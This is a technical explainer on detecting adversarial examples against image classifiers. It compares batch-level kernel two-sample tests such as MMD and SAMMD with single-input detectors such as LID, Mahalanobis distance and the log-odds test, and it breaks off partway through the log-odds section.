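# Detecting adversarial examples by testing a batch's distribution or by probing single inputs

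## Adversarial examples and the two questions a detector can ask

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network that labelled the original "cat" labels the copy "truck". *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detection methods for deep neural networks (DNNs), describes the same weakness in speech recognition, object detection, text processing and medical imaging. A clean example is an input that no attacker has altered.

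A developer can harden the classifier until it labels altered inputs correctly, usually by training it on adversarial examples. Or the developer can leave the classifier unchanged and put a detector in front of it that lets clean inputs through and holds back the others.

### How an attacker makes one

Most attacks solve an optimisation problem. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean input, $c$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the alteration $\delta$ that does the most damage while staying small:

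$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ specifies the measure of size, which is the Euclidean length of the whole alteration when $p=2$ and the largest change to any single pixel value when $p=\infty$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight steps.

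Perturbations this small are enough to ruin an undefended classifier. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) report that a budget of 8/255 lowered a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) from 96.2% to 2.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a budget of 2/255 lowered Inception V3's accuracy from 76.5% to 7.2%.

A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature on detection:

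- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point inside the budget and takes many small steps of that kind, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots.
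- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the alteration plus a penalty for not yet having fooled the classifier, so it tends to find alterations that are only just sufficient.
- AutoAttack bundles four attacks, three that follow the classifier's gradients and one that only queries it, and researchers use it as a standard examination.
- Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with defences that add random noise or some other random change: the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness and follows the average.

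### One day of traffic

To define the terms used in detection, suppose an image-labelling service receives 10,000 images in a day and splits the stream into 200 windows of 50. An attacker has altered all 1,000 images in 20 of the windows. The 9,000 images in the other 180 windows are clean. The service also keeps a reference set of, say, 1,000 other images that its staff know to be clean.

A batch test computes a single number, the test statistic, from one window and the reference set, and flags the whole window if that number exceeds a threshold. Its false-alarm rate, or Type-I error, is the probability that it flags a clean window. Researchers usually fix this at 5%, so the service should expect about nine false alarms among its 180 clean windows. Test power is the probability that the test flags a window that contains adversarial examples. At a power of 0.8, the service catches about 16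 of the 20 windows that contain them.

A single-input detector classifies each image separately, so its error rates are calculated over images. A 5% false-alarm rate means that it flags 450 of the 9,000 clean images, and an 80% detection rate means that it flags 800 of the 1,000 altered ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues, however, calculate the detection rate using only the altered images that fooled the classifier. The batch test's nine false alarms also flag 450 clean images, but in nine whole batches.

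If the attacker instead spreads the same 1,000 images evenly over the day, every window holds five altered images and 45 clean ones. The single-input detector's task is unchanged, but the batch test must now detect windows that are ten per cent adversarial instead of entirely adversarial.

All these rates also depend on what the attacker knows. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish an attacker with no knowledge of the detector, who attacks only the classifier, from one with perfect knowledge, who has the detector's architecture, training data and output. An attack made with knowledge of the defence, including the detector, is called an adaptive attack. The attacker typically adds a second term to the objective, so that the attack raises the classifier's loss while moving the detector's statistic back towards its clean range. A power of 0.8 against an attacker with no knowledge of the detector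 is weak evidence about the power against an adaptive attack.

### What to measure, and what to pass judgement on

Batch tests check whether a group of inputs comes from the clean distribution. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this problem statistical adversarial data detection (SADD) in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. Single-input detectors check whether an individual input behaves oddly when measured or perturbed.

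The question about the group concerns only distributions. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that a batch test rejects whenever the window differs from the reference set in the property that the statistic measures, whether or not anyone has tampered with the window. A new camera or a week of snow could cause a rejection. The question about the single input is imprecise until somebody chooses how to measure "oddly" and sets a threshold.

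Each question combines two choices that a designer can make separately, which are what to measure and whether to judge a batch or a single input. A detector can measure where an input lies in relation to clean inputs, or how the model's output, features or score respond when somebody perturbs the input. Researchers have built detectors for all four combinations, so the two questions don't sort detectors into two distinct kinds.

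Zhou and colleagues collect arguments from earlier work for both kinds of measurement, based on how attacks work. Attacks push an input off the region that clean data occupy, which changes its location. They also tend to leave the input near the classifier's decision boundary between labels, where a little random noise moves the network's features more than it would for a clean input. These are regularities of known attacks, not proven properties of every possible attack, and an adaptive attacker will try to remove them.

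### Detectors that measure location

A good example of a batch test is SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), built by Gao and colleagues. It passes the window and the reference set through a classifier trained on clean data and takes each image's semantic features, the numbers the classifier computes just before its last layer. It then compares the two groups of features using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. The choice of features matters a good deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 test images, the clean images clustered by class, but their adversarial versions no longer did. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a tuned version of MMD as the detection half of a larger defence.

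For single inputs there are two classic location scores. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around an input, judging by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Adversarial examples should score high, because an attacker can alter every pixel and so pushes the image off the comparatively low-dimensional surface near which clean images lie. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, compute the estimate from the distances $r_1(x),\dots,r_k(x)$ to the $k$ nearest clean neighbours:

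$$\text{estimated LID of } x \;=\; \frac{k}{\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)}+\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)}+\dots+\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}\,.$$

For example, with $k=20$, the estimate is about 1.5 if the 19 nearer neighbours are all at half the distance of the farthest one, and about 10 if they are all at 90% of that distance. Neighbours at almost the same distance indicate a high-dimensional neighbourhood.

Ma and colleagues draw the neighbours from a random minibatch of 100 clean images, which limits the computation, and calculate one LID value at every layer of the network. They then train a logistic regression on these values to separate adversarial examples from clean and randomly noisy images, so the detector needs adversarial examples for training. They measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious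 than a randomly chosen harmless input; guessing gives 50%. Against the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 98.94%, compared with 93.77% for a combination of two older scores, kernel density and dropout uncertainty.

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average. It scales the distance by how much clean features vary in each direction, so that a deviation counts for more where clean data hardly vary. With $\hat\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$, $\hat\Sigma$ for the covariance that all classes share, and $f(x)$ now for the features of $x$, the score is

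$$M(x) = \max_{c}\; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big),$$

and a low value is suspicious. As with LID, Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers and let a logistic regression weigh them. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 95.84% against C&W, where LID had 82.23%. When both detectors had seen only FGSM examples in training, the figures for C&W were 93.90% and 77.53%. Against DeepFool, another attack that looks for minimal alterations, the Mahalanobis detector managed only 78.06% in that setting.

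On the same dataset and against the same family of attack, the LID detector scored 98.94% in the paper that introduced it and 82.23% in a rival's comparison. The networks differed, and the attack settings probably did too, but a 17-point gap is a good reason not to assume that a detection figure published in one paper will hold in another.

LID has performed worse in later tests with harder attacks. Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive version of C&W that also minimised a LID term, and the attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images against a detector using a single layer. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective on adversarial examples crafted on a different network, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the detector as circumventable, citing a later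 attack paper.

### Detectors that measure response

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues adds random noise to one image and measures how the gap changes between the classifier's score for the label it chose and its scores for the other labels. The gap should stay roughly stable for a clean image, but for an adversarial one the noise partly undoes the attack and shifts the scores back towards the true label. Roth and colleagues reported 99% detection with under 1% false alarms against PGD on CIFAR-10. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later attack with full access to the model and a custom objective exposed flaws in the test.

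The expected perturbation score is also computed from one image and many noisy copies of it, but with a diffusion model (a generative network trained to remove noise) instead of the classifier under attack. Zhou and colleagues group it with LID as a per-example detector.

The remaining combination is to measure response over a batch, which few detectors did until recently. One of the two statistics in USAD, the detector of Zhou and colleagues, does this. For each image, the test computes a covariance matrix that records how the semantic features scatter under random noise. It then compares the matrices from the window with those from the reference set.

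| | One verdict per batch | One verdict per input |
|---|---|---|
| **Where inputs lie** | SAMMD, DDAD | Local intrinsic dimensionality, Mahalanobis distance |
| **How the model responds to perturbation** | USAD's covariance statistic | Log-odds test, expected perturbation score |

Some of these detectors have traits of more than one category. Lee and colleagues perturb each input slightly in the direction that improves its score before they measure the distance, so their location score includes a small perturbation. USAD pairs its covariance statistic with a measure of how widely the features spread, and that measure belongs in the top row. A single-input detector may use a group of clean images for comparison, as LID does with its minibatch, but it belongs in the right-hand column because it classifies one input at a time.

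### SADD and DDAD are not rivals

SADD (some papers write SAD) is the family of batch tests for adversarial examples, and SAMMD is one member. DDAD is a single method whose detector belongs to that family, but it handles flagged batches differently. Zhang and colleagues describe SADD methods as discarding whatever they flag, and they object that a discarded batch may contain clean images as well as adversarial ones. In the invented service, the nine false alarms alone would mean discarding 450 clean images. DDAD instead sends a flagged batch through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the adversarial alteration, and then to the classifier. Batches that pass the test go directly to the classifier.

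Discarding flagged data is acceptable in the use that Gao and colleagues had in mind, where a company screens data before training a model and can do without some of it. It suits a live service badly, because somebody is waiting for an answer about each image. The test doesn't require discarding, however. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an operator could instead throttle the source of a flagged window, switch on a more resource-intensive defence or send the images to a human inspector.

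## The kernel two-sample test: comparing a batch with clean data

Most batch tests for adversarial examples base their test statistic on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and many set the threshold by shuffling inputs between the window and the reference set. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does both and takes the MMD from earlier statistical work by Gretton and colleagues (2012).

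### A distance made of similarities

The test uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly it falls.

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean inputs and $Q$ the distribution that produced the window. Draw $X$ and $X'$ independently from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. Then

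$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity across the groups. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the expression is zero. If they differ, inputs tend to resemble their own group more than the other, and the expression is positive.

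An equivalent definition explains the name. Each kernel comes with a family of functions, and MMD is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages that any function of limited size in that family can produce:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\big|\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)\big|.$$

For characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With unlimited data, a plain Gaussian kernel would therefore expose any attack that changed the distribution. But when the batch has only 50 images, the test can detect the gap only if it stands out from the sampling noise, and some kernels are far better than others at separating the two.

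In practice the defender has $n$ clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $m$ queries $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The condition $i\neq j$ leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which would inflate the within-group averages. Omitting these terms makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that it equals the true squared MMD on average over many samples. It also allows negative estimates, even though the quantity being estimated is a squared distance.

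In a one-dimensional example, the clean inputs are 0 and 1, the queries are 2 and 3, and the kernel is $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$. Two points have similarity 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, and 0.011 at distance 3.

- The clean pair is at distance 1, so the average similarity within the clean group is 0.607.
- The query pair is also at distance 1, which again gives 0.607.
- The four cross pairs have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, with an average of 0.222.

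The estimate is $0.607+0.607-2\times 0.222\approx 0.769$. (Liu and colleagues mostly use a slightly different unbiased estimator, which pairs each clean input with one query and skips the similarity inside each pair. It is convenient for proofs and for shuffling, and in their experiments it behaves much like the version above, but on four points the difference is visible: pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives 0.595.)

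### Shuffling to find the threshold

On its own, 0.769 means very little. The defender needs to know how large the statistic tends to be when nothing is wrong, and that depends on the kernel, the data and the sample sizes. A permutation test finds out from the inputs at hand:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real grouping, clean inputs against queries.
2. Pool all the inputs and deal them at random into two new groups of the original sizes.
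3. Calculate the statistic for the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how often a grouping gave a value at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, and the test flags the window if it is below the chosen level, usually 5%.

If the window is clean, "reference" and "query" are arbitrary labels on draws from one distribution, so the real grouping should look like any shuffled one. The procedure also takes less computation than it might seem to. Shuffling changes the groups but not the similarity of any two inputs, so a computer can calculate every pairwise similarity once and redo only the sums.

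With four points nobody needs random shuffles, because there are only six ways to assign two points to each group:

| One group | Other group | Labelled splits | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.769 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | −0.124 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | −0.645 |

Each row counts as two splits because either group can be labeled "clean". The real grouping gives the largest value, 0.769, and swapping its labels gives the same value, so two of the six splits reach 0.769 and the p-value is 1/3. Moving the queries to 100 and 101 raises the statistic to 1.213 but doesn't change the p-value. With only two points in each group, the test can't reach the 5% level however far apart the points are.

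With three points in each group, there are 20 possible splits and the smallest possible p-value is 10%. With four, there are 70 splits and the smallest p-value is about 2.9%, so equal groups need at least four points each for the test to reject at 5%. A window of 50 images with a reference set of 1,000 has far too many splits to enumerate, so step 2 assigns images to the two groups at random. At that size, the test is limited by the kernel's sensitivity to the attack.

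### The first trials, in 2017

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to adversarial examples. They argued by contradiction that it ought to work. If the adversarial examples of a class followed the distribution that the classifier had learned for that class, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so the distributions differ, and a test that becomes certain with unlimited data will detect the difference given enough inputs. They couldn't tell from this argument whether the defender would need fifty inputs or fifty million, so they had to find out by experiment.

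They used three datasets:

- MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.
- DREBIN describes 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious, by yes-or-no features, which Grosse and colleagues cut down to 955.
- The MicroRNA set holds five medical measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients.

The four attacks were FGSM, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA, which repeatedly changes the most damaging feature), an attack on support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary), and an attack on decision trees that alters only one or two features. The test applied a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs, so it needed no access to the classifier. It used an estimate of MMD that includes each input's similarity to itself, and set the threshold at the 5% level with 10,000 rounds of resampling.

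For each sample size, Grosse and colleagues ran the test 200 times on fresh random samples. They call an attack "confidently detected" at a given size only if all 200 runs rejected. On clean data the test accepted about 95% of the time, as it should. These are the smallest sizes that met the standard:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
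| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not run | 50 |

The test needed only ten to a hundred inputs to reject two hundred times out of two hundred, which is encouraging given how strict that standard is. But the attacks were easy to detect. The FGSM examples on MNIST had a budget of 0.275, which on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1 is nearly nine times the 8/255 that later became common. On DREBIN, FGSM and the support vector machine attack put fractional values into features that can only be 0 or 1, and Grosse and colleagues note that these changes are straightforward to spot.

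The test failed only on the decision tree attack, which changes one pixel on average on MNIST. Grosse and colleagues also measured the raw distance between samples of 1,000 images. It was 130.9 between clean training and test images, 214.0 after FGSM with the full budget, 137.6 after JSMA and 130.7 after the decision tree attack. The decision tree figure is indistinguishable from the clean baseline.

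The same measurements included harmless changes such as mirroring the digits, which gave 135.0, close to the JSMA value. On a related measure, the energy distance, a mild blur scored 1.02 and the strongest attack 0.60. A defender who used only this distance would rate blurred images as more suspicious than any of the attacks.

Sorting the inputs by class before testing helped. Grosse and colleagues compared the inputs that the classifier had assigned to a class, such as "7", with real examples of that class. Fifty examples were then enough to detect JSMA on MNIST, and even the decision tree attack. However, these 50 examples must share an assigned class, so if an attack is spread evenly over ten classes, a defender has to collect about 500 adversarial inputs. Grouping inputs by their label from before the attack still failed for decision trees, but a defender doesn't know that label anyway.

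#### Diluting the batch

Grosse and colleagues then mixed clean inputs into the adversarial samples. As the share of adversarial inputs fell, the test accepted the mixture as clean more often, especially when the sample was small. Mixing several attacks also lowered the detection rate when one of them was hard to detect on its own.

If a share $a$ of the window is adversarial and the rest is clean, every gap between the averages of the window and the reference distribution is $a$ times its size for a fully adversarial window, so the squared MMD is multiplied by $a^2$. In the invented labelling service, an attacker who puts five altered images in every window of 50 has $a=0.1$, which reduces the squared MMD to one hundredth. Liu and colleagues use the sample size times the estimated squared MMD as their test statistic. To bring this statistic back to its level for a fully adversarial window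 of 50, the service would have to test windows of about 5,000 images, half a day's traffic, against a reference set enlarged to match.

#### An extra class for single inputs

Testing a batch also doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial. To do that, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier. They trained an ordinary model, crafted adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new model on batches that were two-thirds clean data and one-third adversarial examples labelled "outlier". They evaluated the new model by crafting new attacks against it instead of reusing the old examples, which makes the results more credible.

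On MNIST, the new model put 99.91% of FGSM examples and 83.76% of JSMA examples in the outlier class. It also wrongly put about 0.5% of clean digits in that class, and its accuracy on clean data fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On DREBIN, it detected none of the JSMA examples, but it made the attack harder: the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

How well the class generalised depended on the training attack. On MNIST, a model trained on JSMA examples caught 96.6% of FGSM examples, but one trained on FGSM examples caught only 9.6% of JSMA examples. A defender who trains on the wrong attack may therefore miss most adversarial examples. The batch test avoids this problem because it doesn't need examples of an attack in advance.

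### Training the kernel

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried the kernel test on harder data and found it unreliable. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and came to the same conclusion about the plain Gaussian test, but disagreed about the reason. They argued that clean and adversarial images do follow different distributions, and that earlier users of the test had made three mistakes: they used a kernel that compared pixels, did not tune its bandwidth, and set the threshold with a procedure that assumes independent inputs.

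The Gaussian kernel's weakness is that it behaves the same way everywhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial distributions, each made of nine clusters with the same nine centres. The clusters are all round in one distribution, while each has its own shape in the other. A Gaussian kernel has a single bandwidth and treats all directions alike, so no setting suits every cluster, and the test needs many samples to tell the distributions apart. The problem is much worse for photographs, because two pictures of different cats can be far apart pixel by pixel, while a picture of a cat and its adversarial copy are very close.

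A deep kernel gets round this by comparing features that a neural network $\phi$ extracts:

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,\kappa\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big)+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. When the features of two inputs are far apart, $\kappa$ is close to 0, but the term $\epsilon_0\,q(x,y)$ remains. The small constant $\epsilon_0$ therefore keeps the full kernel characteristic.

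Somebody has to choose the network's weights and the bandwidths, and the obvious approach would be to make MMD as large as possible. That fails for a simple reason. Doubling the kernel doubles the squared MMD and doubles every shuffled value as well, so the statistic grows and no decision changes. Liu and colleagues instead maximise an approximation to test power. With $n$ inputs in each group and large samples,

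$$\text{power}\;\approx\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard deviation of the estimated squared MMD when the distributions differ, and $r$ is the threshold for $n$ times the estimate. As $n$ grows the first term dominates, so the best kernel is approximately the one with the largest ratio $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma$.

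Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. With a ratio of 0.2 and $r/\sigma=2$, power is about 87% for 50 inputs in each group and 96% for 100. With half the ratio and the same $r/\sigma$, power is about 66% and 79%. A better kernel can therefore raise power more than doubling the batch does, which matters when users are waiting for a response.

A flexible kernel can learn to find some difference between any two finite samples, even two clean ones, so the test cannot reuse the inputs that trained the kernel. Liu and colleagues therefore split each sample, train the kernel on one part, and run the permutation test on the other. A defender who has only the suspicious window must either give up part of it for training or train the kernel on other adversarial examples and hope that they resemble the new ones. DDAD's version of MMD is also tuned for test power.

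### SAMMD

In SAMMD, Gao and colleagues kept the form of the deep kernel but had $\phi$ give the semantic features of an already trained classifier, so only the bandwidths and $\epsilon_0$ are tuned for power. Attacks are designed to change these features because they determine the label. Gao and colleagues measured the MMD between clean and adversarial images at nine layers of a network and found that it was larger at the last three layers than at the other six.

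The third repair concerns independence. Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, and an attacker who makes twenty adversarial images from one photograph produces twenty closely related inputs. Gao and colleagues measured dependence among FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 using a standard measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It was 13% higher than for clean images at a perturbation budget of 20/255, but less than 1% higher at 6/255. They also compared adversarial images with other adversarial images, where a test should find no difference. A permutation test with a tuned Gaussian kernel found one more often than its nominal rate of 5%.

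In place of shuffling, SAMMD uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for ordered data whose neighbours may depend on each other. Each input stays in its group and receives a random weight. The weights form a chain,

$$W_t=e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\varepsilon_t ,$$

in which $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and $l$ controls how long the chain remembers its past. After subtracting the mean weight in each group, which gives $\tilde W^x$ for the clean inputs and $\tilde W^y$ for the queries, the test recalculates the statistic as

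$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^x_i\tilde W^x_j\,k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^y_i\tilde W^y_j\,k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^x_i\tilde W^y_j\,k(x_i,y_j).$$

The random signs remove any systematic difference between the groups. Neighbouring inputs get similar weights, so the recalculated values still reflect their dependence. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, and the p-value is the share of its values that are at least as large as the unweighted statistic. With this change, the false-alarm rate returned to normal when adversarial images were compared with each other.

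It is less clear how much the repair matters for detection. False alarms in service occur only on clean windows, so dependence among adversarial images can't cause them. If clean images arrive independently, ordinary shuffling already holds the false-alarm rate at 5%. The repair is more useful where clean traffic is dependent, as with video frames or a burst of pictures from one phone. Gao and colleagues tried eight values of $l$ and kept the one whose false-alarm rate on clean data came closest to 5%. That value, 0.2, makes the correlation between neighbouring weights $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%, so the wild bootstrap treats the inputs as nearly independent.

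### SAMMD against the older tests

Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with six existing two-sample tests. Three use MMD, with a plain Gaussian kernel, a Gaussian kernel tuned for test power, or a deep kernel trained on the pixels. The mean embedding test compares the two distributions only at a few chosen locations, and the smooth characteristic function test compares them only at a few chosen frequencies. The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and checks whether it beats chance on held-out inputs. Liu and colleagues showed that this test is almost a special case of MMD, with a kernel built from the classifier's output.

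For CIFAR-10 the results are curves, on which SAMMD had the highest power in most settings. An early version of the paper gives exact figures for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At a budget of 12/255 they were:

| Test | False alarms on clean data | Power, FGSM | Power, PGD | Power, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD, deep kernel on pixels | 3.7% | 100% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
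| Mean embedding | 2.2% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Classifier two-sample test (confidence version) | 3.6% | 100% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| MMD, tuned Gaussian kernel | 1.7% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Smooth characteristic function | 2.2% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| MMD, plain Gaussian kernel | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Here, the Gaussian tests flagged fully adversarial batches about as often as clean ones. Tuning the bandwidth helped only against stronger attacks. For FGSM at 16/255, the detection rate was 59.2% with the tuned Gaussian kernel and 8.4% with the plain one.

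The table is weaker evidence for semantic features in particular. On SVHN, the easier of the two datasets, the mean embedding test nearly matches SAMMD without using any features from the classifier. For FGSM at 8/255, the deep kernel on pixels reached 97.1% and SAMMD 96.7%, a difference well within the error bars of about three points. Gao and colleagues concede that SAMMD can be slightly worse at small budgets, and suggest that a small alteration changes the semantic features less. The early version of SAMMD also averaged its semantic kernel with a trained pixel kernel and took features from three layers, so these figures are for a hybrid test. The version published in 2021 had a false-alarm rate of 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. In that version's timing test, SAMMD took 12.5 seconds and the deep kernel on pixels took 47.3, presumably because SAMMD had no network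 to train.

The experiments favored all the trained tests, because each kernel was trained on 500 clean images and 500 adversarial images made by the same attack it was then tested on. Most of the CIFAR-10 results in the 2021 version are for sets of 500 images, ten times the size of the hypothetical service's windows. Zhou and colleagues later measured how well SAMMD works on small batches.

Gao and colleagues also tried to build batch tests from two scores used in single-input detection. They calculated local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis distance for each image, applied a Gaussian kernel to those features, and tuned the kernel for power like the others. Both tests rejected clean CIFAR-10 data far more than 5% of the time, so Gao and colleagues declared them invalid and did not measure their power.

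They attribute the false alarms to the two features' sensitivity to any perturbation, which makes the tests flag natural variation as an attack. That can't be the full explanation, because if two clean groups are interchangeable, shuffling keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% for any fixed feature, however sensitive. Either the groups must have differed or the threshold must have been wrong. The way the features are calculated may be the cause. Local intrinsic dimensionality depends on which other images are in the minibatch, and both scores compare an image with other clean data, which may fit one clean group better than another. A sensitive feature would then magnify a small mismatch that a less sensitive one hides.

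## Detection from one input's response to noise or cleaning

Batch tests need many inputs and don't identify which are adversarial. A detector can instead add noise to a single input, or clean it, and compare the classifier's output before and after. This works only if the output changes differently for adversarial examples than for clean inputs. The usual assumption is that small random changes to an adversarial example move the output further than they would for a clean input, or move it in a characteristic direction.

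An attack tunes its alteration to one classifier and one image, so noise should disrupt it. Roth and colleagues found that the distance from a PGD example with a budget of 8/255 to its original CIFAR-10 image averaged 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. If noise shifts such an example at all, it will probably shift it towards its original class.

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with PGD were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images were, with average distances of 0.37 and 0.27. This contradicts, for PGD, the common alternative explanation that adversarial examples lie unusually close to the boundary. PGD keeps altering the image after it has crossed the boundary. The explanation is more plausible for C&W, which searches for the smallest alteration that works.

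### How far the output moves depends on the noise

The simplest detector of this kind adds noise and checks whether the prediction changes much. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this for radiology images, with Gaussian noise of a few per cent. Other disturbances can replace noise. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues slid a mask across CIFAR-10 images and found that the classifier's confidence fluctuated more on adversarial examples from nine attacks than on clean ones.

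But noise sometimes moves the features of adversarial examples less than those of clean images. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise to images and measured how far their features moved in CLIP, a network that labels images by matching them with written descriptions. When the noise changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255, PGD examples moved less than clean images, and they became more sensitive only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call the smaller movement under weak noise "false stability", and their defence treats an image as suspicious when its features move too little.

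Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, increased the noise step by step on eight datasets. They found that the features of adversarial examples moved slightly less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. The pattern held for Gaussian noise, for changes of colour and geometry, and for attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Malik and colleagues suggest that the attack traps the features in a small region that weak noise can't move them out of. The difference largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

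Using large movement under strong noise to trigger the defence of Xing and colleagues raised the average of clean and adversarial accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4%. One of the two triggers flags large movement and the other flags small movement, so a defender who copies a threshold but not its noise level could flag clean images and pass adversarial ones.

### The log-odds test

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues measures the direction of the movement. Let $f_y(x)$ be the classifier's raw score (logit) for class $y$, and let $y$ be the class it predicts. For every other class $z$, the log-odds are

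$$f_{y,z}(x)=f_z(x)-f_y(x).$$

They are negative, because $y$ has the highest score. Adding noise $\eta$ changes them by

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=f_{y,z}(x+\eta)-f_{y,z}(x).$$

Noise makes the classifier a little less certain, so the change should be slightly positive even for a clean image. For an adversarial example, the change should be large for one $z$, the true class.

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same change can be ordinary for one pair and remarkable for another. The test therefore standardises each pair separately. From clean training images of class $y$ it computes the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ of the change, and then takes the average over many noisy copies of the new input:

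$$\bar g_{y,z}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta)-\mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right].$$

It flags the input if this value reaches the threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for at least one alternative:

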